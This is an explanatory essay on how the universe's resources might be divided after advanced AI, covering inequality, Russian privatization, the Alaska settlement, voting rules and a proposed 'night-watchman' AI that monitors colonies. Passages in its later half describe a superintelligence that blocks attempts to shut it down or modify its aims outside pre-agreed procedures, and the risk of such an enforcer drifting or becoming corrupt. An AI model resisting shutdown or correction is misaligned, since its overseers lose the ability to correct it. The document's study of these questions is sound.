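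One reader thought the objection didn't go far enough, because property gives people power, and those who have far more than others will use it to take still more, perhaps legally by paying for favorable laws. *Dos Capital* argues that the gap would grow without limit if AI and robots replaced all labor, capital earned high returns, the largest investors had the best opportunities, nobody redistributed much, and humans kept both their property and their ability to manage it. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same, would then approach 1, and the most successful investors would end up owning galaxies. Small differences in returns are enough. If Ann and Ben start with the same amount, and her investments grow by 6 percent a year and his by 5 percent, after 500 years she has about 114 times as much as he does.

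These conditions would all have to hold at once for centuries, and redistribution could break the pattern. *Contra AI 2040* assumes that large-scale redistribution will stay politically impossible, which is one reason it relies on a ban on sales. A reader disagreed, arguing that people often defend inequality today because it rewards work and talent or keeps markets going, and that many hope to become rich themselves. If AI does all the work, the reader argued, those defenses fail and that hope disappears, so redistribution might become popular.

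### Russia's vouchers

*Contra AI 2040* cites Russia as a warning, saying that ordinary Russians mostly sold their shares of state companies cheaply and that a few people controlled the companies within a decade. From October 1992, every Russian, including children, could collect a privatization voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles for 25 rubles. Nearly all of the country's 148 million people did. They could use the voucher to bid for shares in a state company, hand it to an investment fund, or sell it for cash. By the time the vouchers expired in mid-1994, the government had used them to sell shares in more than 14,000 medium-sized and large companies.

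A voucher typically sold for between $4 and $20. At $20 each, all the vouchers were worth about $3 billion. In *Privatizing Russia* (1995), Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who had helped design the program, calculated that all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion at the auction prices. Prices in Russia had risen about 26-fold during 1992, wiping out many people's savings, so cash was tempting. Few people could judge what a share in an oil company might be worth in ten years.

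But control became concentrated mainly through share purchases by managers and workers, rather than through voucher sales. The government needed their support, so it let them buy shares before the public could. About three quarters of companies chose a plan that let these insiders buy 51 percent of the voting shares at a low price. By 1994, insiders held around two thirds of the average company, and the managers usually ran it as they liked. Many managers later increased their control by buying shares from their workers.

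The tycoons known as oligarchs acquired several of their most valuable companies another way. In 1995, the government borrowed money from banks and put up shares in oil and metals companies as security. The banks helped run the auctions and often won them. When the government didn't repay the loans, the lenders and their allies gained control of the companies for a fraction of what the companies were soon worth. Guriev and Rachinsky found in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005) that 22 owners controlled about two fifths of sales in the industries they surveyed.

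Economists disagree about what went wrong, and partly about how badly. Black, Kraakman and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, blame the decision to privatize large companies before laws and courts could stop managers from looting them. Joseph Stiglitz made a similar criticism. Shleifer and Treisman reply in *A Normal Country* (2005) that concentrated ownership is common in countries at Russia's level of income, and that many companies did well under the oligarchs. Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2006), in *The Productivity Effects of Privatization*, estimate that privatization to domestic owners raised productivity by about 15 percent in Romania and 8 percent in Hungary, but lowered it by about 3 percent in Russia.

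In Czechoslovakia's voucher program, which began in 1992, people couldn't sell their vouchers but could let investment funds use them on their behalf. The funds collected about 70 percent of the vouchers' bidding points in the first round, so the ban on sales did little to keep control dispersed.

The Russian case supports a waiting period more clearly than a permanent ban. Russians had to use or sell their vouchers within two years, at a time when many needed cash and nobody knew what the companies would be worth. A long wait would give owners of galaxies time to learn more about their value, and the dividend would make them less desperate for cash. Neither would help if, as in Russia, insiders could buy the best assets on special terms.

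### What a ban on sales would prevent

A strict ban on trading shares, even if it worked, would prevent gains that benefit both sides. When A and B swapped near star systems for far ones, the value of each share rose from 20 to 30, whereas under a ban it would have stayed at 20.

*Contra AI 2040* predicts that nearly everyone will find some use for their share, if only by mining it and sending the output home. This works for nearby stars, but nothing sent from the farthest galaxies within reach could ever get to Earth. One of those galaxies would be no use to someone who wants to stay here and can't trade it, unless they care about what happens there after they send an AI to settle it.

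A narrower rule could allow people to exchange space resources for other space resources of equal size, but not for houses or money. A and B could then make their swap, and nobody could spend their whole share on life on Earth. Somebody would have to decide which exchanges are equal by choosing one of the measures people already disagree about. If the official measure is mass, Rosa could trade distant galaxies for nearby ones of the same mass, and her partners might learn too late that the nearby ones were more valuable.

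Banning thousand-year leases achieves little if the holder of a galaxy can lease it for one year and promise to renew the lease 999 times. If the promise isn't binding, the holder can take the galaxy back at the end of any year, but a tenant is then unlikely to build anything there that takes longer than a year to pay for itself.

Ann's agreement with Ben about his forests is similar. A ban on every transfer, direct or indirect, would forbid it, because Ann gives up some of her share and Ben gives up some of his control. Ann could then protect the forests only by demanding a rule that binds everyone.

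## Who enforces the boundaries, and what must be forbidden everywhere?

A share is worth little if other people can take it. Suppose the division gives Ann a galaxy, but Ben's probes get there first and start taking its stars apart. On Earth she could call the police or sue him. Countries have no police to call, so they have to fight or find allies. Owners spread across the universe would be in much the same position.

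Distance also makes enforcement difficult, because neither news nor help can travel faster than light. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. If somebody seized it, people here would find out 2.5 million years later, and any force they sent would take at least another 2.5 million years to arrive. Forethought adds that it would be unclear who had to respond. Punishing a thief takes a lot of resources, so whoever controls each nearby galaxy would rather improve their own defenses and leave the job to others. Enforcement therefore has to be local, and it has to prevent crimes because nobody can reliably punish them afterwards.

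Holders might manage without an enforcer if defending a star system is much easier than attacking one. But easy defense protects whoever is already there. If Ben reaches Ann's galaxy first, he can keep her out, so the galaxies go to whoever has the fastest probes, regardless of the division rule.

### Three harms that defenses don't prevent

Even if nobody could conquer anybody else, Forethought argues, a single lawless star system could harm all the others in three ways.

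People could waste resources by racing for them. If they may keep whatever they can reach and defend, they have a reason to use enormous amounts of energy to arrive slightly sooner. A probe at 99.9 percent of the speed of light needs about 3.5 times as much energy as one at 99 percent. On a journey of a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe, it arrives about 9 million years earlier. That hardly matters to civilization as a whole, but it decides which racer gets the galaxy. Forethought is unsure how much people would waste this way, since nobody knows how quickly they could harvest a star's energy to launch probes. In the worst case, racing would use up much of what there was to divide and favor people who only want to acquire more.

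Another danger is a physical catastrophe that spreads. Physicists can't rule out that empty space is only temporarily stable. An experiment using at least as much energy as a star contains might tip it into a more stable state. This change, called vacuum decay, would create a bubble that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. The forum post *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* discusses vacuum decay along with self-replicating weapons, ideas dangerous enough to topple civilizations, and faster-than-light travel. Its author's estimate of the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 percent.

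The post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries of this risk every century. If the chance of a catastrophe in one system were one in a trillion per century, a catastrophe would still happen somewhere about every thousand years on average. This assumes that the systems behave independently. The risk could be much lower if advanced civilizations all agreed to avoid dangerous experiments, and the post describes this as one of the best reasons not to be too alarmed. Forethought expects civilizations to diverge instead, so that some eventually go wrong.

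The last harm is vast suffering. A cruel or careless holder could cause far more of it than today's factory farms do. Easy defense makes this worse, because outsiders couldn't get in to stop it.

### A night-watchman on every probe

The supplement on space governance to *AI 2040* briefly suggests putting an enforcer on every probe. Forethought developed the idea in August 2026 into roughly these steps:

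1. Every probe leaving the solar system carries a night-watchman AI. Launches may have to wait until people have settled its design and its rules, and perhaps until they know most of the technologies it has to guard against.
2. In the colony that the probe founds, the night-watchman stays powerful enough to defeat any opponent. It monitors industry and makes sure that any new superintelligence is either loyal to it or unable to interfere with it.
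3. No probe may leave the colony without a copy of the night-watchman on board, or in breach of the rules against racing.
4. The night-watchman stops prohibited activities inside the colony. To do this, it or a trusted delegate probably has to inspect how people use computers and other resources.

Because of the third step, a night-watchman that works in one colony also governs every colony founded from there. But a single unguarded probe could start a line of colonies with no night-watchman, and these might be impossible to dislodge. Forethought therefore wants enforcement to be 100 percent reliable. It accepts that this is impossible today, but hopes to get there with backups, error correction and software with mathematically proven properties. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* supports part of this hope, arguing that institutions run by advanced AI could competently pursue fixed goals for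 millions and perhaps trillions of years.

This requirement is demanding because about 2 × 10²¹ stars are within reach. If people settled all of them and the night-watchman failed in only one system per trillion, 2 billion systems would be lawless. That would be a tiny gap in the coverage of a ban on cruelty, but with a ban on experiments that might cause vacuum decay, one failure could destroy everything.

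Night-watchmen could also enforce contracts, if the parties asked for it. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. From outside, a computer running hedonium would probably look much like one running copies of Earl, so Earl can't easily check on Andy. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for 2 million years before the news reaches him. A night-watchman at each end could inspect the computers and make both parties comply. Ann's deal to protect Ben's forests would need similar help if their shares were in different galaxies.

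Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that night-watchmen might collect taxes to pay for things that benefit everyone, such as scientific research or defense against aliens, or for moral causes that no single holder would fund. Somebody would then have to decide how to spend the money.

### A night-watchman for Earth

The peacekeeping AI in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would start work earlier, when superintelligence first arrives on Earth. The name comes from political theory, where Robert Nozick's night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The author later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022 under nearly the same name.

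The post imagines that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, war is possible, and people know how to align AI. The two countries could agree to build a night-watchman together instead. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion couldn't succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the night-watchman would destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. It would leave individual murders to the police.

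The night-watchman would also have to stay ahead of rival superintelligences, either by blocking their training or by inspecting them. It would keep improving itself so that it could safely permit more capable systems over time instead of holding back AI forever.

| | On Earth | On every probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts | Around the arrival of superintelligence | Before probes leave the solar system |
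| Prevents | Invasion, genocide, large-scale bioterrorism, extortion, early claims to space | Seizure of others' resources, wasteful racing, destruction of the universe, vast suffering |
| Leaves to others | Ordinary crime and the division of the universe | Everything else in each star system |

### Choosing the prohibitions

Neither list would cover everything people might want to forbid. Forethought's list wouldn't forbid a holder from murdering one of the people living in his galaxy, since a single murder falls far short of vast suffering. The proposal for Earth can leave murder to national governments, but a privately held galaxy may have no government other than its holder.

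That would matter most if a deal gave a dictator a large part of space, as some forum writers fear. Under Forethought's list, the dictator wouldn't have to let anyone leave, and a night-watchman protecting his property would keep rescuers out. A right to leave would help, but it would need a rule about who must take in the refugees.

The prohibitions may also depend on who can block an agreement. The proposal's author would like to rule out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but suspects that an exception might be necessary to get China to sign. The author cites the United States Constitution as evidence that countries can reach such compromises. Its framers disagreed about the slave trade and about how to represent the states, but preferred many possible compromises to having no union. But one of the compromises they made barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and the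 people most affected by it had no part in making it.

### What counts as torture?

*AI 2040* includes bans on slavery and torture. According to its supplement, both are hard to define, and even advanced AIs might need to think for some time about the exact limits. One question in the supplement is what counts as a negatively valenced experience. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one having it. People pay to watch horror films and run marathons, so fear and pain aren't always bad overall, and nobody knows how to measure valence in a mind made of software.

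The supplement also includes questions about mitigating factors, such as whether an experience is necessary for a strongly positive life. A holder might raise children on a planet with hard winters and little food because he thinks hardship gives life meaning, and the children might grow up to agree with him. To decide whether he has broken the rule, the night-watchman would need to know whether they could have had equally good lives without going hungry. It can't answer that without a view about what makes a life good, and dividing the resources was supposed to leave that judgment to each holder.

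Another participant thought that the mitigating factors might barely cover what some writers call mindcrime, meaning harm to conscious beings inside a computation. An AI that predicts someone's behavior by simulating him in great detail could create a mind that suffers. A strict ban would outlaw such predictions, while an exception would allow some suffering for the sake of accuracy.

A rule against vast suffering covers more than a rule against torture. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides the risks of such suffering by cause into intentional harm, side effects of large projects, and natural processes.

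| Cause | Example | Does a ban on torture cover it? | Does a ban on vast suffering cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional harm | A holder torments billions of copies of an enemy | Yes | Yes |
| Side effect | A holder's factories use billions of simulated workers who are miserable | Perhaps | Yes |
| Natural process | A holder fills millions of planets with wild animals, many of which starve | No | Yes, if animal suffering counts |

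Ann, who wanted to keep a planet wild, might break the broader rule on a large enough scale without laying a hand on anything.

The rule must also set a numerical limit and specify whether it applies to each share or to all the shares together. Forethought has in mind suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming, so a holder who copied today's factory farms on one planet would probably be within the rules. But if 8 billion holders did the same, they would together cause 8 billion times as much suffering as today's farms.

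### How much proof and surveillance?

Even with clear definitions, people have to decide how sure the night-watchman must be before it acts. Suppose one in a million large experiments would cause a catastrophe, and the night-watchman's test is right 99.9 percent of the time. Out of a billion experiments, 1,000 are dangerous. The night-watchman stops 999 of these, along with about a million harmless ones, and lets one dangerous experiment go ahead.

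If the danger is vacuum decay, people may want a much more cautious test, even though it would block more harmless research. They would probably not accept so many false accusations to catch tax evaders. Forethought likewise suggests different levels of verification for different rules, since some unpaid taxes would do little damage.

Errors about consciousness are harder to weigh because people may never discover them. If there is a 5 percent chance that the characters in a computer game can suffer, whether the game is allowed depends on the standard of proof. Requiring the player to prove that the characters can't suffer already gives considerable weight to the interests of beings that might be conscious.

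The prohibitions also determine how much the night-watchman has to monitor. Building a superweapon or a probe that travels near the speed of light probably takes a large facility, so Forethought thinks it plausible that the night-watchman would need to monitor every large industrial facility in each star system. A ban on vast suffering would extend the monitoring to large computing centers. But a ban on torturing even one simulated person would require checking what every computer capable of running a mind is doing, because little can be learned from the outside. A stricter moral rule can therefore reduce privacy even for people who would never break it.

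*Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* quotes Jacob Watts's suggestion for a less intrusive monitoring system, which would immediately delete everything irrelevant to the rules and alert others instead of acting on its own. According to the post, this could work with very advanced technology. This design would separate the power to watch from the power to punish, but someone nearby would still need enough force to respond, since help from another galaxy would come too late.

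### Hard cases and costs

The proposal for Earth suggests something like a court for cases that the rules leave unclear, made up of humans, AIs, or humans with AI advisers. The night-watchman could also simulate a chosen panel of people and follow the agreement they would reach. In space, simulation would avoid long delays, since sending a question from Andromeda to a court on Earth and getting an answer would take about 5 million years. But the simulated panelists might be conscious, so the common rules would have to cover them too. If each night-watchman also relied on its own earlier decisions, the same rule could come to mean different things in different galaxies.

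A reader of that proposal doubted that AI would solve the problem of finding an impartial judge. Powerful parties could already ask people with little at stake to settle their disputes, but they rarely do. The reader wasn't convinced that even a perfectly aligned and transparent AI could be a better judge than an impartial human. A night-watchman with superior force wouldn't need the parties' cooperation after it started work, but they would still have to trust its judgment enough to build it.

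The night-watchman also needs resources, and these must grow with the colony because it has to be able to overpower everyone there. On Earth, the countries that build it might provide its first equipment, and it could later earn money by taking part in the economy. If night-watchmen in space kept 1 percent of every share, they would control 200 million of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* suggests that an enforcer could use any resources it doesn't need for enforcement for moral purposes defined in advance. People would then have to agree on those purposes, which would bring back the single common goal on a smaller scale.

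### When 0.1 percent want what 95 percent abhor

In a forum discussion about giving everyone a share, a participant objected that 0.1 percent of people could use their own shares to create something that 95 percent strongly want not to exist. The examples were torturing copies of a controversial politician and violent video games in which players kill AI opponents who may be conscious. Someone replied that some general laws seemed appropriate, and that having them is different from pushing everyone hard toward one goal.

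General laws easily cover the copies of the politician if everyone agrees that copies are people, but they don't settle the case of the video game, because the players may sincerely believe that their opponents feel nothing.

The 95 percent could instead pay the others not to do it. In a world of 8 billion people, 8 million want the thing and 7.6 billion object, or 950 objectors for each person who wants it. If each objector gave up a thousandth of their share, each of the 8 million could nearly double theirs. Many would probably accept. But each objector would prefer to let the others pay, and the offer would reward people for claiming to want something horrible. The night-watchman could treat false claims as extortion, but it would have to tell them from real ones. Even if the payments worked, many objectors would think it unjust to pay people who truly wanted to torture someone.

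Banning whatever 95 percent of people abhor would avoid the payments, but in many past societies it would also have banned atheism. Most people would now say that torturing a copy harms someone and atheism doesn't. That answer depends on a view of who can be a victim, and the people who most need to accept that view, such as the players of the violent games, are the ones who disagree with it.

### A flaw in every copy

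If every night-watchman is identical, one design mistake could affect every colony at once. Forethought suggests building different versions that enforce the same rules, but concedes that adding versions raises the chance that at least one has a flaw.

If 100 versions each guard 1 percent of the colonies, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single design. The expected number of unguarded colonies is the same in both cases, but using many versions makes it almost impossible for every colony to go unguarded. That works well if failure means cruelty or theft in the affected colonies, but it is terrible if even one unguarded colony is likely to destroy the universe.

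Forethought also accepts that extensive surveillance conflicts with some people's ideas of freedom, self-determination and privacy, and so makes the future less valuable to them. It replies that enforcement should cover only the gravest harms and otherwise let star systems govern themselves. The night-watchmen could also switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to reach the others. Most lives might be lived after that, without surveillance. But switching off would end the protection against vast suffering, so anyone who cares most about that harm has a reason to keep the night-watchmen running.

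### A monopoly of force

The greatest worry is that the night-watchman could do what it was built to prevent. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* warns that an enforcer could become corrupt, gradually change its values or cause a galactic catastrophe. The paper also describes a deep conflict between free will and an enforcer that monitors communications, draws borders and can eliminate those who expand too far.

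The post describes ways to manage with less central power. Holders could agree that nobody may own enough to cause a catastrophe, and join forces against anyone who exceeds that limit. But with billions of civilizations, some would probably reject the limit and combine their resources. The limit would also restrict the division rule, since Rosa couldn't buy 55 galaxies if nobody could own more than one. People could also live in virtual worlds from which they can't affect anything outside, much like Yampolskiy's personal universes, but they would then depend completely on whatever runs the machines.

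A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* compared its plan to the United States acting as the world's policeman while promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. The reader thought an AI might do this better if it didn't exploit its power or use its surveillance for other purposes. People already accept a near-monopoly of force within a country, but there soldiers can refuse orders and citizens can rebel, and neither safeguard would exist against a night-watchman that had gone wrong.

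Forethought agrees that nobody should trust a government with this much power now, because technology for finding terrorists can also find political dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provable security and precisely limited duties. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the night-watchman would enforce only the narrow common rules. This condition is demanding because a proof that the system follows its rules doesn't show that the rules define torture or theft correctly.

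In the proposal for Earth, the major powers would first agree on a written description of the night-watchman's duties. They would then inspect its development closely enough to be sure that it followed the description and had no secret backdoor. The work could also be split among several systems, so that one decides what to do, another checks whether that is within the rules, and another acts. If the United States and China couldn't trust any shared system, a Chinese night-watchman could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw the rest of the world. But if China invaded Taiwan, the American night-watchman might try to stop the invasion, and the Chinese one might try to stop the American one from intervening. The two countries would need to have agreed beforehand which of them should prevail.

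## Can the rules be changed once shares are handed out?

A night-watchman that enforces its rules for millions of years also enforces the mistakes in them. Suppose the people who write the ban on torture in 2040 believe that software can't suffer, and in 2140 everyone learns that it can. Unless someone can change the rules, holders may go on tormenting software minds in every galaxy. A majority with the power to change them could protect those minds, but it could also forbid Ann's religion or take half of her galaxy.

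Rules that can be changed would affect Ann even before anyone voted against her. If she expects a majority to reopen the division every century, a project that takes a thousand years to produce benefits is a poor use of her resources, and she might do better to spend them on winning votes. A division scheme is supposed to spare her from having to persuade Ben about how she lives, but the easier the rules are to change, the less she can rely on that.

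Forethought accepts that putting a night-watchman on every probe would cause lock-in, meaning that people could in practice no longer change a rule or distribution. If the night-watchman's code is too broad and too hard to update, it could stop moral and social progress, but if it is too easy to update, rogue actors may rewrite it. Forethought argues that the alternatives would lock in more, such as an AI that fills the universe with hedonium or one that makes every important decision in each star system itself.

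One compromise is to make prohibitions easy to change and property hard to change, but the two are difficult to separate. Ben would pay 80 tokens for a jungle planet he may dismantle and 10 for one he must leave alone. If he buys the first and a later vote forbids dismantling it, he still owns the planet, but it is now worth only 10 tokens to him.

### Who amends the amendment rule?

People may also want to change the amendment rule. They could write a second rule for changing the first, but then they would need a third for changing the second. To stop this regress, they need either a rule that nobody can change or a rule that governs its own amendment. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued in 1969 that the second option is contradictory. The philosopher Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, gives a simplified version of the argument, which goes like this if the original clause requires two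 thirds of the votes:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if two thirds of voters approve it.
2. Two thirds of voters approved a new amending clause, which requires three quarters.
3. The new clause is therefore valid, so an amendment is valid if and only if three quarters of voters approve it.

An amendment with 70 percent support is valid under the first line but invalid under the third. A sound argument's conclusion can't contradict one of its premises, so Ross inferred that the original clause can't authorize its own replacement.

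The two clauses can be read as applying at different times only if we add an end date that the original clause doesn't mention, such as "until voters replace this clause". Ross's own solution was an unwritten rule of that kind, which tells people to obey the existing authority until it names a successor, and then to obey the successor. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber describes this as an invisible, immutable amendment clause. The engineers of a night-watchman would have to write it out explicitly. If they instruct the system to follow the latest valid version of its rules, nobody can amend that instruction.

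Suber thinks the contradiction is real but law copes with it easily. A new clause becomes law because people accept it, whether or not it follows logically from the old one. In the United States, the Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to an amendment, but under the constitution drafted in 1787, nine states were enough to establish it. Suber cites the legal scholar Thomas Reed Powell, who argued that the new constitution wasn't established until the last state ratified it, two years after the ninth. By then the new government had been running for more than a year.

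*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a superintelligence that would block any attempt to shut it down or modify its aims except through procedures agreed in advance. It might also prevent people from replacing the original rules in a way those rules don't allow. This would stop a coup, but a system that enforced the Articles of Confederation in the same way would also have kept George Washington from taking office as president until Rhode Island consented, because the Articles required every state to agree to changes.

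Some constitutions include rules against ever changing certain clauses. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) discusses a way around such rules called double amendment, in which people first repeal the rule and then change the clause it protected. A clause against ever taking a holder's share therefore gives Ann little security unless it also forbids its own repeal. According to Suber's *Preface to the Print Edition*, the paradox of self-amendment is sharpest when a change is declared irrevocable.

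### Rules that voters would leave alone

Even if an amendment rule is logically sound, voters may not keep it for long. In 1962, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how people should choose the rule for choosing rules. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) say that the two raised the problem and then avoided it. Barbera and Jackson address it by asking which voting rules would survive a vote held under those same rules.

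In their model, n people will vote on whether to make some change, and the change passes if at least s of them support it. Nobody knows yet which side they will be on, but each person knows how likely everyone is to support the change. A person gets a utility of 1 if the vote goes their way and 0 if it doesn't. Write Uᵢ(s) for the utility that person i expects under rule s. The rule is self-stable if, for every alternative rule s′,

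the number of people for whom Uᵢ(s′) > Uᵢ(s) is less than s.

In other words, no alternative could win enough votes to replace the rule.

Some societies have no self-stable rule. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters. The first three each have a 1/2 chance of supporting a change, the fourth has a 3/8 chance and the fifth a 3/16 chance. Each voter prefers the lowest threshold at which they have at least even odds of being among the supporters. If exactly two people support the change, each of the first three is slightly more likely than not to be one of them, so they prefer a threshold of two. The fourth voter prefers three, and the fifth, who reaches even odds only when four people support the change, prefers four.

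| Votes needed now | Who wants another rule | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All five prefer 2 | The threshold rises to 2 |
| 2 | The fourth and fifth prefer 3 | Their two votes raise it to 3 |
| 3 | The first three prefer 2 | Their three votes lower it to 2 |
| 4 | The first four prefer 3 | Their four votes lower it to 3 |
| 5 | All five prefer 4 | The threshold falls to 4 |

The threshold could move back and forth between two and three forever.

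A separate threshold for amendments can solve this. Barbera and Jackson define a constitution as a pair (s, S), where s is the number of votes needed for ordinary decisions and S is the number needed to change s. It is self-stable if no alternative to s has the support of S or more people. Suppose the five voters need three votes for ordinary decisions and four to change that rule. The three who want to lower the threshold are now one vote short, so it stays at three. Barbera and Jackson prove that every society in their model has at least one self-stable constitution. But a familiar combination, such as one half for ordinary decisions and two thirds for amendments, may not be self-stable.

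A stable constitution isn't necessarily a good one, and Barbera and Jackson don't claim it is. If the five voters required unanimity for amendments, thresholds of two, three and four votes for ordinary decisions would all be stable, so whichever they adopted first would last. The model also leaves open how people would change S. Barbera and Jackson suggest in a footnote that S could govern changes to itself, so their model stops the regress in the way that troubled Ross.

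A rule is almost certain to cause trouble if changing it takes fewer votes than passing a measure under it. California once required two thirds of voters to approve certain school bonds and taxes, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55 percent through a measure that won 53.4 percent of the vote, which would not have been enough under the new rule.

The model fits a division scheme imperfectly because, in it, everyone who is outvoted loses the same amount. If nine people vote to split Ann's galaxy, she loses the whole galaxy and each of them gains a ninth of it, so the majority's gain doesn't reflect how much she would give up to prevent the change. The model also gives each person exactly one vote, though people with large holdings might demand more.

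### Votes by head and votes by share

Shareholders in a company usually vote in proportion to their shares, while citizens have one vote each. Suppose Rosa has bought enough galaxies to own 55 of the 100, and the other nine people own 5 each.

| How votes count | Rosa's votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By head | 1 of 10 | She neither decides nor blocks | She neither decides nor blocks |
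| By share | 55 of 100 | She decides alone | She blocks alone |
| Both majorities required | 1 of 10 and 55 of 100 | She blocks alone | She blocks alone |

Rosa needs 67 votes to win a two-thirds vote by share, so three of the other nine must join her. Those nine have only 45 votes between them and can never pass anything without her. If a simple majority by share is enough, she alone could tax their galaxies and spend the money on hers. If votes go by head, the nine can do the same to her, even if the rule requires two thirds. Requiring a majority both by share and by head prevents either side from robbing the other, but it also lets Rosa veto a new ban on cruelty.

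Votes by head may come to resemble votes by share if holders can create people. Suppose each holder fills their galaxies with loyal citizens at the same density. Rosa's galaxies then contain 55 percent of the population, so she wins a vote by head as easily as a vote by share. Giving votes only to the original ten people would prevent this, but everyone born later would have no vote.

### The Alaska settlement

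Alaska's Native peoples faced this problem after the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971. They received about 44 million acres of land and $962.5 million, and gave up their claims to the rest of the state. Most of the land and money went to new companies, including twelve regional corporations and around 200 village corporations. About 80,000 people enrolled. Each typically received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and many also got shares in a village corporation.

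The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act barred shareholders from selling their shares until December 1991. It also limited enrollment to people alive on December 18, 1971, the day it became law, so anyone born later could get shares only by inheriting them.

As 1991 approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy up the corporations and, with them, the land. Critics say something similar happened to Russia's vouchers, but here families could also lose land they had used for generations. Meanwhile, more and more children were growing up without shares. Congress changed both rules in amendments enacted in February 1988. The ban on sales now continues unless a corporation's shareholders vote to end it, and no regional corporation is known to have done so. Shareholders may also vote to issue shares to people born after 1971, as they have at several regional corporations, including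 Arctic Slope, NANA, Doyon and, in 2007, Sealaska. Some of the new shares end when the holder dies.

The people without shares had no vote on their own admission, and existing shareholders had a financial reason to refuse them. If a corporation with 10,000 shareholders admits 10,000 more on equal terms, each old share earns half as much. Shareholders in several corporations voted to admit the newcomers anyway, perhaps because many were their own children and grandchildren. People who own galaxies may be less generous to strangers in distant parts of the universe.

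The shareholders also depended on Congress, which could rewrite the settlement without the consent of every corporation. This was useful when the original terms turned out badly, but it also meant the settlement was only as secure as Congress chose to make it. If people divide the universe, no legislature will have the power to change the division unless they create one.

### Updates to the night-watchman

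Forethought would give the power to change the rules to what it calls legitimate authorities. For example, if everyone voted to add a new prohibition, every night-watchman would start enforcing it. Forethought leaves open who may vote and how.

Forethought also wants night-watchmen to share discoveries. If somebody found a new way to destroy the universe, every night-watchman would need to know what to look for. Forethought doesn't expect many such updates, because people will probably have learned most of the relevant science before they leave the solar system. A factual update doesn't need a vote if the rules already forbid destroying the universe. But it can have the same effect as a new prohibition, since a false report that Ben's power plant is dangerous could shut it down in every galaxy. The system would therefore need rules about who may send a warning and how much evidence it must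 include.

The proposal for Earth instead requires a consensus of the world's major powers to amend the night-watchman's duties or retire it. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes making this difficult without naming the United States or China in the rules. Either country might be unimportant in 100 years, but rules that named it could keep it powerful even if very few people lived there, as if an important old treaty still gave the Vatican great power today.

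If the names are left out, somebody has to define a major power. India qualifies easily by population, and France might qualify because it has nuclear weapons. A large AI company could have more computing power than either. Each definition produces a different list, and under a consensus rule everyone on the list gets a veto. If the night-watchman applies the definition, it also decides who may change its instructions. The post expresses uncertainty about how best to specify the conditions.

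Requiring a consensus of major powers protects the strongest countries from changes they dislike, including changes that most people want. If a vote of everyone could change the rules instead, it could remove a privilege that one power had insisted on, and a power that expected this might refuse to sign. Countries could also get around the amendment rule by forming a world government, which this night-watchman would allow as long as nobody used coercion. The night-watchman would keep its own duties until the major powers agreed to change them.

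### Elections across light-years

If Earth holds a vote with the Andromeda galaxy, the question takes 2.5 million years to get there, and the ballots and then the result each take as long to travel back and forth, so the new rule would apply everywhere only after 7.5 million years. If each galaxy broadcast its votes to all the others, every night-watchman could count them as they arrived, which would cut the time by a third. Each night-watchman would have to trust the others' counts. The population would also change completely while the votes were in transit, unless people lived for millions of years.

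Forethought cites Kevin Kohler, who points out that past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to Andromeda would take 10 million times as long, and even one to the nearest star would take more than four years.

As the universe expands, messages from Earth will eventually stop reaching the most distant settlements, which will then be unable to vote with the others on changes to the rules. Their night-watchmen will keep enforcing the last version they received unless the rules let the inhabitants amend it themselves. Once a galaxy has lost contact, amending the rules there no longer endangers the others, but the inhabitants could repeal the ban on vast suffering without anyone outside ever finding out.

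While galaxies are still in contact, people could allow each one to amend the rules that affect only its own inhabitants. They would have to agree on which rules those are. A ban on dangerous physics experiments clearly isn't one of them. A ban on cruelty could count if it exists only to protect the victims, but people in other galaxies may care about the victims too.

### Releasing resources in stages

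People could also hand out resources in stages. The supplement to *AI 2040* suggests distributing 10 percent of space resources now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium, and so on. This eases the dilemma because each holder's existing share can be secure while the rule for the rest can still change. If the first division leaves out a group of claimants, they can get a share of the next one without anyone losing what they already have.

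A critic of the scenario suggested releasing space in stages instead, by distance from Earth. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now and each further shell of 1,000 light-years later, through some future contest or civic process. The critic observed that this would let people correct problems between rounds, which they can't do after a single division.

The two schedules hand out very different amounts. Ten percent of the 20 billion galaxies within reach is 2 billion galaxies, or a quarter of a galaxy for each of 8 billion people. The region within 1,000 light-years contains roughly 10 million stars, or one star for every 800 people. The shells would leave nearly everything open to later decisions, but people would need more than 15 million rounds to reach the farthest galaxies.

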